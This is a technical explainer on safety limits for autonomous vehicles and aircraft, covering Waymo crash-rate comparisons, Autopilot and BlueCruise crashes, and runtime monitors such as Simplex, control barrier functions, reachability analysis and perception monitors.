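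In the IIHS study, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The insurance study also compared Waymo with human drivers of recent car models and still found reductions of 86% and 90%, so the age of the human drivers' cars does not explain the gap either.

The difference in injuries is partly due to empty cars, which were involved in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes and had nobody aboard to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 66% of crashes injured someone when a human was driving, compared with 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for occupied ones. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They cannot account for the similar drop in airbag deployments, because an airbag fires whether or not anyone is in the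 car.

Jang's study compares types of crash rather than crash rates, so it also covers operators that do not publish their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually the one hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern for Waymo, whose cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, although that figure is based on only two crashes.

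Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them per mile than human drivers. Away from freeways, human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but by the rule of three, that shows with 95% confidence only that its rate was below 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human figure. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crash rates statistically.

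### What the boundary itself contributes

Crash rates per mile are not enough to credit these results to the boundary or to dismiss them because of it. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, comparisons of such rates still depend on geography, operating conditions and the design domain. Teoh told the press only that Waymo's cars have lower crash rates than people "in the areas they operate".

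In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles on quiet roads and 6 on busy ones. They drive equal distances on each, so their average is 4. A robotaxi that drives as well as a person but stays on the quiet roads will have 2 crashes per million miles. It will look 50% safer than the city's drivers only because it avoids the busy roads.

Waymo corrects for this by weighting the human rate:

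benchmark = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Here h is the human crash rate in each district, and w is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. In the imaginary city, all the weight falls on the quiet roads, so the benchmark drops to 2 and the false advantage disappears. The correction is essential in practice because Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. By that measure, human drivers in Phoenix have 71% fewer injury crashes per mile than those in San Francisco, about the same gap as IIHS found between Waymo and human drivers.

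A well-matched comparison fairly tests how the robotaxi drives on the roads it uses, but it cannot measure how much safety the boundary adds, because that depends on how the robotaxi would perform on the roads it avoids. Suppose a better robotaxi has 1 crash per million miles on the quiet roads. Its crash record inside the boundary would be the same whether it would have 3 or 15 on the busy roads. At 3, it could drive everywhere and average 2, half the human rate, and the boundary would matter little. At 15, it would average 8, twice the human rate, and people's safety would depend on the boundary.

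A boundary does not always enclose the easy roads. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate there, against 76% lower in Phoenix. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different years, but the comparison groups probably explain part of the gap, because dense districts have higher crash rates and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the places where it drives. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

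Waymo's expansion partly tests whether its safety depends on where its cars are allowed to drive. A 2017 study by IIHS researchers found that the crash rate of Google's self-driving cars, Waymo's forerunner, was 64% lower than human drivers'. A 2026 IIHS study, done after the service had spread to new cities, found a rate 68% lower. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that safety has kept up as the domain has grown. The result is evidence that a few easy streets don't fully explain the low crash rates, but Waymo also rewrote its software as it expanded, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Freeways would be a stronger test, but although Waymo now drives on some, it has not yet driven far enough on them to report a crash rate.

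### Driver assistance outside its design conditions

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla designed it for highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. The software did not enforce those conditions, so drivers could switch it on wherever it detected lane markings.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, drove under a truck turning left across the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot was not designed for roads with cross-traffic, such as this one. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on the automation. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

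Five manufacturers replied with the steps they were taking. Tesla said it would evaluate the recommendations and keep telling customers that Autopilot was not a fully self-driving system (Fortune, 2017). It later told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), said it had no plans to check whether manufacturers had added the safeguards.

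On 1 March 2019, a second Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. More than 34 roads and driveways met the highway within the surrounding five miles. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such restrictions. It noted that cars of this kind could already identify the type of road they were on.

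Tesla's position assumes an attentive driver. In all four Autopilot crashes that the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019, the driver was not paying attention. A boundary that relies on the driver's judgement fails in such cases, whereas a software check of the road type would not depend on the driver's attention. Still, we cannot tell from four investigated crashes how many deaths such a check would prevent. That would require knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on each type of road, and how often they would have crashed there without it. If Autopilot had been unavailable at Delray Beach, for example, the driver might have been watching the road, or might have hit the truck anyway.

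The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, as PBS noted when the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla in October 2021. By then the recommendations had gone unanswered for four years, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

Ford's BlueCruise has the kind of limit the NTSB wanted. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel only on certain mapped highways with dedicated entrance and exit ramps, and only up to 80 miles an hour. The road restriction rules out trucks crossing from a driveway. But in early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode struck stationary cars on permitted highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), both drivers were probably distracted, and one was also impaired by alcohol.

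The report also describes a gap in the design between 65 and 80 miles an hour, where Ford allowed hands-free driving but its adaptive cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford deliberately designed the cruise control this way because, above 65, its sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and cause needless braking. The two Fords were travelling at 74.7 and 72.4 miles an hour. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation to recognise a stationary car in such conditions, so only the driver could be relied on to brake.

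In Philadelphia, the Ford was also in a work zone with a 45-mile-an-hour limit, which did not by itself switch off hands-free mode. A car at 72.4 miles an hour needs about 2.6 times the braking distance of one at 45. Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The crashes are more informative about boundaries as a result, because the geographic limit worked as designed and still allowed hands-free driving in conditions that the system could not handle.

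Limits on place and conditions are still mostly voluntary in 2026. The NTSB found that partial automation lacks federal guidance, and it recommended that the Department of Transportation write guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what each system can do. Ford says it will take the recommendations seriously. NHTSA had three investigations of Ford's BlueCruise pending when the report came out, according to the journalist David Shepardson.

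### Limits on weapons

The US Department of Defense applies limits of place and time to autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned the timeframe but not the area. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could approve a small area for an hour or a much larger one for days. It is a design requirement, and there is no published record, comparable to the robotaxi data, of how well weapons comply with it.

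### The cost of a boundary

Every limit removes some useful activity along with the danger. A robotaxi that avoids freeways takes longer to cross a city and may not be able to reach the airport. If a drone is blocked from flying near a power station, an inspector hired by the station can't use it there until somebody unlocks it. If Ford's cruise control responded to more stationary objects at high speed, it would sometimes brake hard for a bridge with other cars close behind. The FAA has a legal duty to preserve the public's right to cross the airspace, and it treats flight restrictions as a remedy to use only when necessary.

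These costs create steady pressure to widen boundaries. Waymo's driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Across all its cities, the total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million by June 2026. A company growing this fast has good commercial reasons to add cities, freeways and harder weather, and a good safety record strengthens the case for doing so.

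But the record supports the old boundary better than the new one. In Atlanta, one of its newer cities, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a crash that caused serious injury or death, which it presents on its website as a 100% reduction. At the human rate of 0.22 such crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have a 15% chance of the same clean record (e^−1.9). To show with 95% confidence that it does better, Waymo would need to drive about 13.6 million miles there without such a crash. It can drive that far within months in a busy city, but conditions missing from the whole record are a bigger problem. None of the 271 million miles includes appreciable snowfall, so Waymo would have to start that count almost from zero in its first snowy city.

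## How a runtime monitor decides when to take control

A geofence or a list of approved roads leaves many decisions to the primary controller. The two Fords that struck stationary cars in 2024 were on permitted highways, and a robotaxi inside its service area can still turn into the path of a cyclist. A runtime monitor works at a finer scale, deciding many times a second whether the primary controller may stay in charge. It has to act while the recovery function can still succeed, but acting too early keeps the primary controller from doing its job.

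### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such a monitor is Simplex, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It began as a way for engineers to change a machine's control software safely while the machine was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). The same design suits a controller that nobody can fully verify, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it as the basis for supervising learned controllers.

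Lui Sha, one of its designers, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a fast one. They allow the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or alter any, and a simple test checks whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

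A steering command is harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha proposes testing whether it is harmless instead. The system may carry out the command as long as the simple controller could still cope with the resulting state. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the 747, by then in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions where the secondary controller can stabilise it.

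In each cycle, a Simplex monitor receives the primary controller's proposed command and the system's current state, such as its position and speed. It predicts the state that the command would produce and tests whether the recovery function could take over from there. It then chooses between the primary controller's command and the recovery function's.

Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the recovery function, and that the recovery function always runs on time. A monitor that shares a processor with the planner could freeze when the planner does, which would be a common-cause failure.

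### The condition for a sound switch

Hobbs and colleagues set out the decision as a short algorithm. Let x be the current state, u the command that the primary controller proposes, and F(x, u) the state one cycle later. Let S be a safe set that the system never leaves while the recovery function is in control. The monitor passes on the command only if

F(x, u) is in S

and otherwise applies the recovery function's command. In other words, after one more step under the primary controller, the recovery function must still be able to keep the system in the constraint set for all future time.

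A system that starts in S stays in S. If the monitor accepts a command, the next state is in S, because the monitor has just checked it. If the monitor rejects the command, the recovery function acts from the current state, which is in S, so the next state is also in S. The same argument applies to every later cycle. This proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so it covers a neural network as well as a human driver.

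Take a car 50 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, with a recovery function that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. By the stopping-distance formula used for geofence buffers, its margin is

h = d − v²/(2a) = 50 − 40 = 10 metres

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the braking rate. The car is in the safe set as long as h is not negative. If the monitor runs ten times a second, a car at steady speed uses up 2 metres of margin per cycle. A car accelerating at 3 metres per second squared uses up 3.2 metres, because it also gains speed and so needs more room to stop. With 3 metres of margin left, the monitor would accept a command to hold speed but reject the command to accelerate.

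The edge of the safe set is the last point at which a handover is certain to work, and waiting until then gives the complex controller more time in control. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. An instructor who never let go of the wheel would be safe, but the student would learn nothing. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) sets two requirements for the switching logic: it must keep the system out of unsafe states, and it should use the complex controller as much as possible.

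For the car, one formula determines whether a state is in the safe set. Most vehicles have no such formula, so engineers need other ways to check whether a state is safe.

### Computing the safe set in advance

Engineers can sometimes find a region that the system never leaves while the recovery function is in control, and store that region in the monitor. They usually find it with a Lyapunov function, a formula V whose value keeps falling during recovery. If every state with V below a certain level is within the safety limits, those states form a safe set. The monitor only has to calculate V and compare it with that level.

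Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an object on a straight line whose position p and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. The recovery function pushes it back towards rest at the centre, and the Lyapunov function is

V = 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v²

with a safe set of all states where V is at most 1. An object at rest at p = 0.9 has V = 0.97, so it is inside. At p = 0.95, V is 1.08 and the monitor takes over, although the recovery function could bring the object back from there without breaking either limit. This kind of over-caution is the method's main cost. The true safe set can have any shape, whereas a formula like this one always gives an ellipse.

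A barrier certificate only has to show that the system never crosses from the safe region into an unsafe one, which is a weaker requirement than showing that the system settles down. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates to identify the states from which the recovery function is sure to succeed, and base the switching condition on those states. Functions that prove either property are hard to find for complicated vehicles.

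In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce the over-caution by storing several regions. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its planned path, as it would on a sidewalk. The robot may be unable to recover on a right-hand bend from a position that would be recoverable on a left-hand one, so a single region valid for every bend is small. They compute a separate region for each range of curvature, and during the drive the monitor combines only the regions for the bends just ahead. The monitor can also use several recovery functions, and it accepts a command if any one of them could recover the robot.

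On the real robot, the monitor supervised a controller trained by imitation. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Designers have to plan for the worst case, which used less than a tenth of the control cycle. The larger safe set depends on the robot correctly estimating the bends ahead for as long as a recovery might last.

### Simulating the recovery manoeuvre

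A monitor can also work out during operation whether to take control. It simulates the recovery manoeuvre, starting from the state that the primary controller's command would produce. If the simulated path obeys every limit and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, the monitor accepts the command. For a car, the final state can be a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, but it can end the manoeuvre by circling over clear ground.

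Auto GCAS, the system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, works this way. Its recovery manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The system projects the path of this manoeuvre, compares it with a stored map of the terrain, and takes over when the path, with a buffer added, meets the ground. Simulation works well in new surroundings because engineers only need to change the map instead of computing a new safe set for every mountain range.

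The prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. A simulation also checks the flight path only at separate points. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second moves 20 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulation that checks at that interval could miss a radio mast. Engineers can space the points more closely, which takes more computing, or widen the buffer, which makes the monitor intervene earlier.

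### Computing every state the system could reach

A simulation follows one path from one exact state, but real measurements and brakes vary. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, given stated ranges of error. Suppose the car's speed is between 19 and 21 metres per second and its braking is between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is then between 33 and 49 metres. If its position could also be wrong by a metre, the monitor must allow 50 metres. The car therefore has no margin and must brake at once, whereas the single calculation gave it 10 metres to spare.

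Musau and colleagues used real-time reachability on one-tenth-scale race cars, in simulation and on hardware. Their monitor computes everywhere the car could go over a short period under the primary controller's command. It switches to the safety controller if that area touches a wall, an obstacle or the area a rival car could reach. It calculates the rival's area on the assumption that the rival holds its speed and direction, which an aggressive driver might not do.

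Such a forecast must also cover enough time to leave room for braking. If the monitor in the wall example forecast only one second ahead, it would react 20 metres from the wall, but stopping takes 40 metres. At a steady 20 metres per second, the forecast must cover at least two seconds (v/2a).

Speed of computation is the other difficulty. Programs usually enclose the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box, which includes some states the system cannot reach. Each step carries those states forward too, so the set grows and the monitor intervenes too soon. Jäger and colleagues point out that methods with a tighter enclosure are usually too slow to run during operation. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* reports a shortest guaranteed computing time of 32.861 milliseconds on a small microprocessor. That is acceptable for the car, which would travel about 66 centimetres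 in that time, but too slow for a machine that needs a new command every few milliseconds.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Simplex offers a choice between two commands. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention, in which a filter replaces the proposed command with the nearest one that is safe. The function is a measure of margin, such as h in the car example, and the filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

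rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With γ = 1 per second, the margin may shrink at a rate of at most 100% of its current value per second. The permitted rate therefore falls with the margin and reaches zero at the edge of the safe set.

In the car example, the distance to the wall falls by v each second and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u. The margin h = d − v²/(2a) therefore changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a). Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

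u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With a = 5, γ = 1, h = 10 and v = 20, the limit is 5 × (0.5 − 1) = −2.5 metres per second squared. The filter therefore requires at least half of full braking at a point where Simplex would not yet intervene. If the driver is braking harder than that, the filter changes nothing.

If the driver keeps trying to hold a steady speed, Simplex waits half a second, until h reaches zero, and then brakes at the full rate. The filter brakes gently at first and then harder.

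| Time | Simplex: braking (m/s²) | Simplex: speed (m/s) | Filter: braking (m/s²) | Filter: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 s | 5.0 | 20.0 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| 1 s | 5.0 | 17.5 | 3.9 | 16.7 |
| 2 s | 5.0 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

γ sets how early the filter steps in. For a car held at 20 metres per second, the filter begins to brake 60 metres from the wall if γ is 1, 50 metres away if γ is 2, and 42 metres away if γ is 10. With a very large γ, the filter behaves almost like Simplex.

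The function's rate of change must also depend on the command. If h were only the distance to the wall, it would shrink at the rate v whatever the driver did with the pedals at that instant, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. Including the stopping distance in h solves this for the car. According to Jäger and colleagues, finding a valid function for a vehicle with many moving parts and limited motors is still an open problem.

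A filter may also have no available command that satisfies all its conditions. The car can always satisfy its one condition by braking fully, but a vehicle avoiding two obstacles at once may be unable to satisfy both of its conditions. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller, as Simplex does, for such cases.

Researchers disagree about whether Simplex or filters give smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues associate "chatter", rapid switching between commands, with Simplex and present filters as the solution, while Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a fault of filters and prefer Simplex. Both can be right, because either method can chatter near the edge of the safe set. A simple Simplex monitor can switch between full acceleration and full braking, though rules about when to return control to the primary controller can prevent this. A filter's commands change smoothly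 in theory, but small fluctuations can switch its constraints on and off.

### When nobody has verified the backup

The original Simplex needs a recovery function that engineers have proved safe, and for complicated vehicles they may not have one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical machines.)

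In each cycle, the primary controller proposes one command. An unverified backup controller then proposes a sequence that starts with this command and should end in a state where the system will stay safe. The monitor tests the sequence on a model of the system. If the sequence passes, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed. The system therefore always has a tested sequence to fall back on. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the monitor accepts only safe ones.

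The design was tested in two sets of simulations. In the first, 12 robots started around a circle and had to swap sides without coming within 1.7 units of one another. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. Every robot arrived, and the closest any two came to each other was 1.724 units.

The second set used a detailed model of the F-16. The primary controller flew each aircraft straight across a circle, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The backup was a set of neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues compared the networks on their own with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

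| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The four-aircraft case is a useful test of over-caution. Both systems kept the aircraft safe, but the networks alone pushed them much farther off their routes than necessary.

A half-foot margin is convincing only in a simulation where the monitor's model is exact. The paper adds sensor errors and disturbances to a test with seven robots, where computing the reachable states took about 2 milliseconds. It does not do the same for the F-16s, and it describes reachability as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems. Even plain simulation may be too slow for 15 aircraft. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated all 15 in turn,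 it could cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. Faster code would help, and the stored plan keeps the aircraft safe when the simulation times out, but with frequent timeouts the primary controller would rarely be in control.

### NASA's machine-checked framework

Engineers can also get the switching condition wrong, particularly when the monitor checks the system only at intervals. To address this, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used PVS, the proof-checking system that NASA also used for its geofencing software. They proved a general rule for Simplex in which the primary controller is a black box and the monitor checks at least once every τ seconds.

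To apply the rule to a particular drone, an engineer has to prove three things:

- The drone starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the recovery function could take over.
- Whatever the primary controller does between two checks, the drone stays safe. If the monitor's condition fails in that time, the recovery function can still take over.
- Once the recovery function has taken over, the drone stays safe for as long as it runs.

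In one example, a drone in a street between tall buildings meets another flying straight at it. The recovery function moves the drone sideways with acceleration A until the two are a distance D apart, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. Each drone flies at up to V, so the gap can close at 2V. The monitor must therefore act unless the gap exceeds

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 20 metres, V = 15 metres per second, A = 2.5 metres per second squared and a check every half second, the distance is 20 + 30 × (0.5 + 4) = 155 metres. Each extra tenth of a second between checks adds 3 metres.

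In another example, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. When it leaves an inner circle, the recovery function turns it anticlockwise until it faces the centre, then flies it straight back. The band between the inner circle and the outer limit must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus twice the turning radius. At 20 metres per second, with half a second between checks and a turning radius of 50 metres, the band must be at least 110 metres wide.

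In the remaining example, one drone follows another and must stay more than D behind it. The condition printed in the paper contains a mistake. If W is the greatest possible difference in their speeds, the condition simplifies to a gap of D + W²/(2A) − Aτ²/2, which gets smaller as the checks become less frequent, when it should get larger. With W = 10 metres per second, A = 2.5 metres per second squared and τ = 0.5 seconds, the follower can gain 5 metres before the monitor reacts and another 20 while it brakes. It therefore needs a gap of D + 25 metres, but the printed formula gives about D + 19.7. The mistake may be only in the write-up and not in the machine-checked proof, but a monitor that used the printed formula would be unsafe.

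The proofs also assume that the primary controller, whatever path it chooses, stays below a stated maximum speed, so something other than that controller has to enforce the limit. None of the three models includes wind.

### Limits on the mission

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its task, for example by driving past a required checkpoint, into a restricted zone, or along a route too long for its remaining fuel. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that checks for both kinds of failure. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects the command if the car would come too close to a collision or could no longer complete the mission. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

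The monitor was tested in a highway simulator, with faults inserted into the planner's commands. Over 108 runs, it raised the share of successful missions from 0.44 to 0.73 and cut the rate of restricted-zone violations from 0.31 to 0.15. Three monitors that checked only driving safety, including a version of Simplex, detected none of the mission faults because they had no information about checkpoints, zones or fuel. A monitor protects only the limits that its designers specify. In a smaller trial of 36 runs with a learned controller, the new monitor raised the success rate from 0.28 to 0.75.

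Lengthening the monitor's forecast from one step to four raised the success rate from 0.52 to 0.72 and cut fallback takeovers from about 17 per run to about five. Longer forecasts added almost nothing. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. The success rates in those runs are all multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been too few runs to conclude much from that pattern.

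The fallback had taken over in all 30 unsuccessful runs, and 24 of them involved a driving-safety failure. The monitor's design helps explain these failures, because it predicts what will happen if the car keeps following the planner's command but never tests whether the fallback could recover. It therefore does not meet the condition for a sound switch. Meeting that condition for a whole mission would require a fallback that can reliably finish the route, which is much harder to verify than one that can stop the car.

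### Delay, model error and needless interventions

All these methods rely on a prediction, and delay makes it out of date. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) deals with systems in which commands take time to have an effect. If the brakes in the wall example took half a second to respond, the car would travel 10 metres before slowing and use up its entire margin. A filter cannot change commands already sent, so it has to predict the state at the end of the delay and choose a command for that moment. A more accurate prediction allows a smaller buffer.

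An error in the model can be worse, because nothing alerts the monitor to it. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, while the monitor still assumes 5. Simplex would start braking 40 metres from the wall, although the car needs 50 metres to stop, and the car would hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. If the barrier filter took over at 50 metres, the car would start to slow earlier but would still hit the wall, at about 5 metres per second.

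Physical failure, like a wet road, can change how a system moves. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a Simplex design made for the healthy system may no longer work after such a failure. Even an undamaged vehicle differs from its model. Jäger and colleagues showed that predicting a single step ahead was enough when the simulated robot matched their equations exactly. They then used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the monitor had to predict in practice, and tests on the real robot gave a similar result.

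Engineers can allow for these errors by assuming weaker brakes, longer delays and larger sensor errors, but each allowance makes the monitor step in earlier. Too many early interventions can lead users to switch the monitor off, leaving the system unprotected. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot warned during the development of Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably have this effect. The requirements for Auto GCAS therefore put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third.

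In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start the recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Every allowance for delay, map errors and model errors has to fit into that time. Pilots who need to fly very low can select a mode with smaller buffers, which protects them less.

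## Monitoring learned perception and planning

The monitor in the wall example had the correct distance to the wall. On a real car, that distance may come from a neural network that interprets camera or lidar data. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor applies a sound switching rule to the wrong distance. It calculates a comfortable margin to the next object the network did detect and lets the car continue. Language-model planners for robots raise a similar difficulty, because measuring distances can't determine whether "put the bottle next to the stove" is a safe step.

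A monitor for a learned component has to check the component's output without having the correct output for comparison. If a simple program could reliably produce the correct output, engineers might not need the network at all. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) raises the open problem of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

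### What the monitor examines

**Input features.** The simplest monitors check a few numbers against fixed ranges. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks six values for the aircraft's position and attitude, taken from other sensors rather than the image, and rejects the image if any is out of range, for example if the aircraft is rolled more than 10 degrees. Another measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. An engineer can easily review such ranges, but a truck parked on the runway would barely change any of the measured values.

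**Distance to the training data.** The monitor converts each input into a list of numbers, often taken from inside the network, and raises an alarm if that list is far from those of the training examples. *Conformal* anomaly detection, which *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* applies to airport images among other data, ranks the distance against those of known ordinary examples. The monitor can then raise an alarm if, for example, only 1% of those examples look as strange as the new input.

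**Internal activations.** Dario and colleagues' third monitor records values from near the network's output whenever the network correctly detects a runway in training. It sorts these values into clusters and draws a box around each one. In operation, it rejects any detection whose values fall outside every box. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check. Researchers identify the internal features that the network's position estimate relies on, and the monitor discards any estimate made without them. This could catch confident estimates that the network makes from normal-looking images without really interpreting them.

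**Disagreement between sensors or models.** *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) suggests that a warehouse robot could check its camera network's detections against depth sensor readings. If the network detects a box but the depth readings don't match a box's shape, the network has probably misidentified the object. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which source to believe. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) uses a graph of the perception modules and the checks between them to help identify the faulty module. In a driving simulator, its monitors outperformed simpler ones on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software.

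Real objects do not suddenly vanish and reappear, so a monitor can check a network's detections for consistency over time. The tool PerceMon (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checks successive detections against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. A rule might require that a cyclist in the middle of one frame also appears in the next. Such rules catch flickering but miss constant errors. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) tested such an error by shifting every object away from the car by a constant distance. Checks against the sensors reliably caught large enough shifts, but consistency checks could not because each object's history remained consistent.

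### An unusual input is not a wrong output

Many of these methods detect *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. But a network can handle an unusual image correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues for judging monitors by how many of the network's errors they catch.

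The usual way to monitor a perception network is to detect and reject unusual images. One study tested this approach by assuming a perfect detector, which rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one, and counting the network's errors it would catch. The unusual images showed unfamiliar objects, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained changes designed to fool the network. Unfamiliar objects should be the detector's best case, because the network is bound to be wrong about them. The detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments with unfamiliar objects, and it did worse on the other kinds of image.

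For example, one of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary images correctly, but only 55.2% of the same images after strong brightening. Given 100 of each, it would make about 6 errors on the ordinary images and 45 on the brightened ones. A perfect detector of brightened images would reject all 100 brightened images. It would catch 45 of the 51 errors, but miss the 6 on ordinary images and discard 55 correct answers.

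In the runway study, the network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to fit the runway. The table, calculated from Dario and colleagues' results, shows how the three monitors performed.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Network's errors caught | Rejected images on which the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
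| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal activations | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

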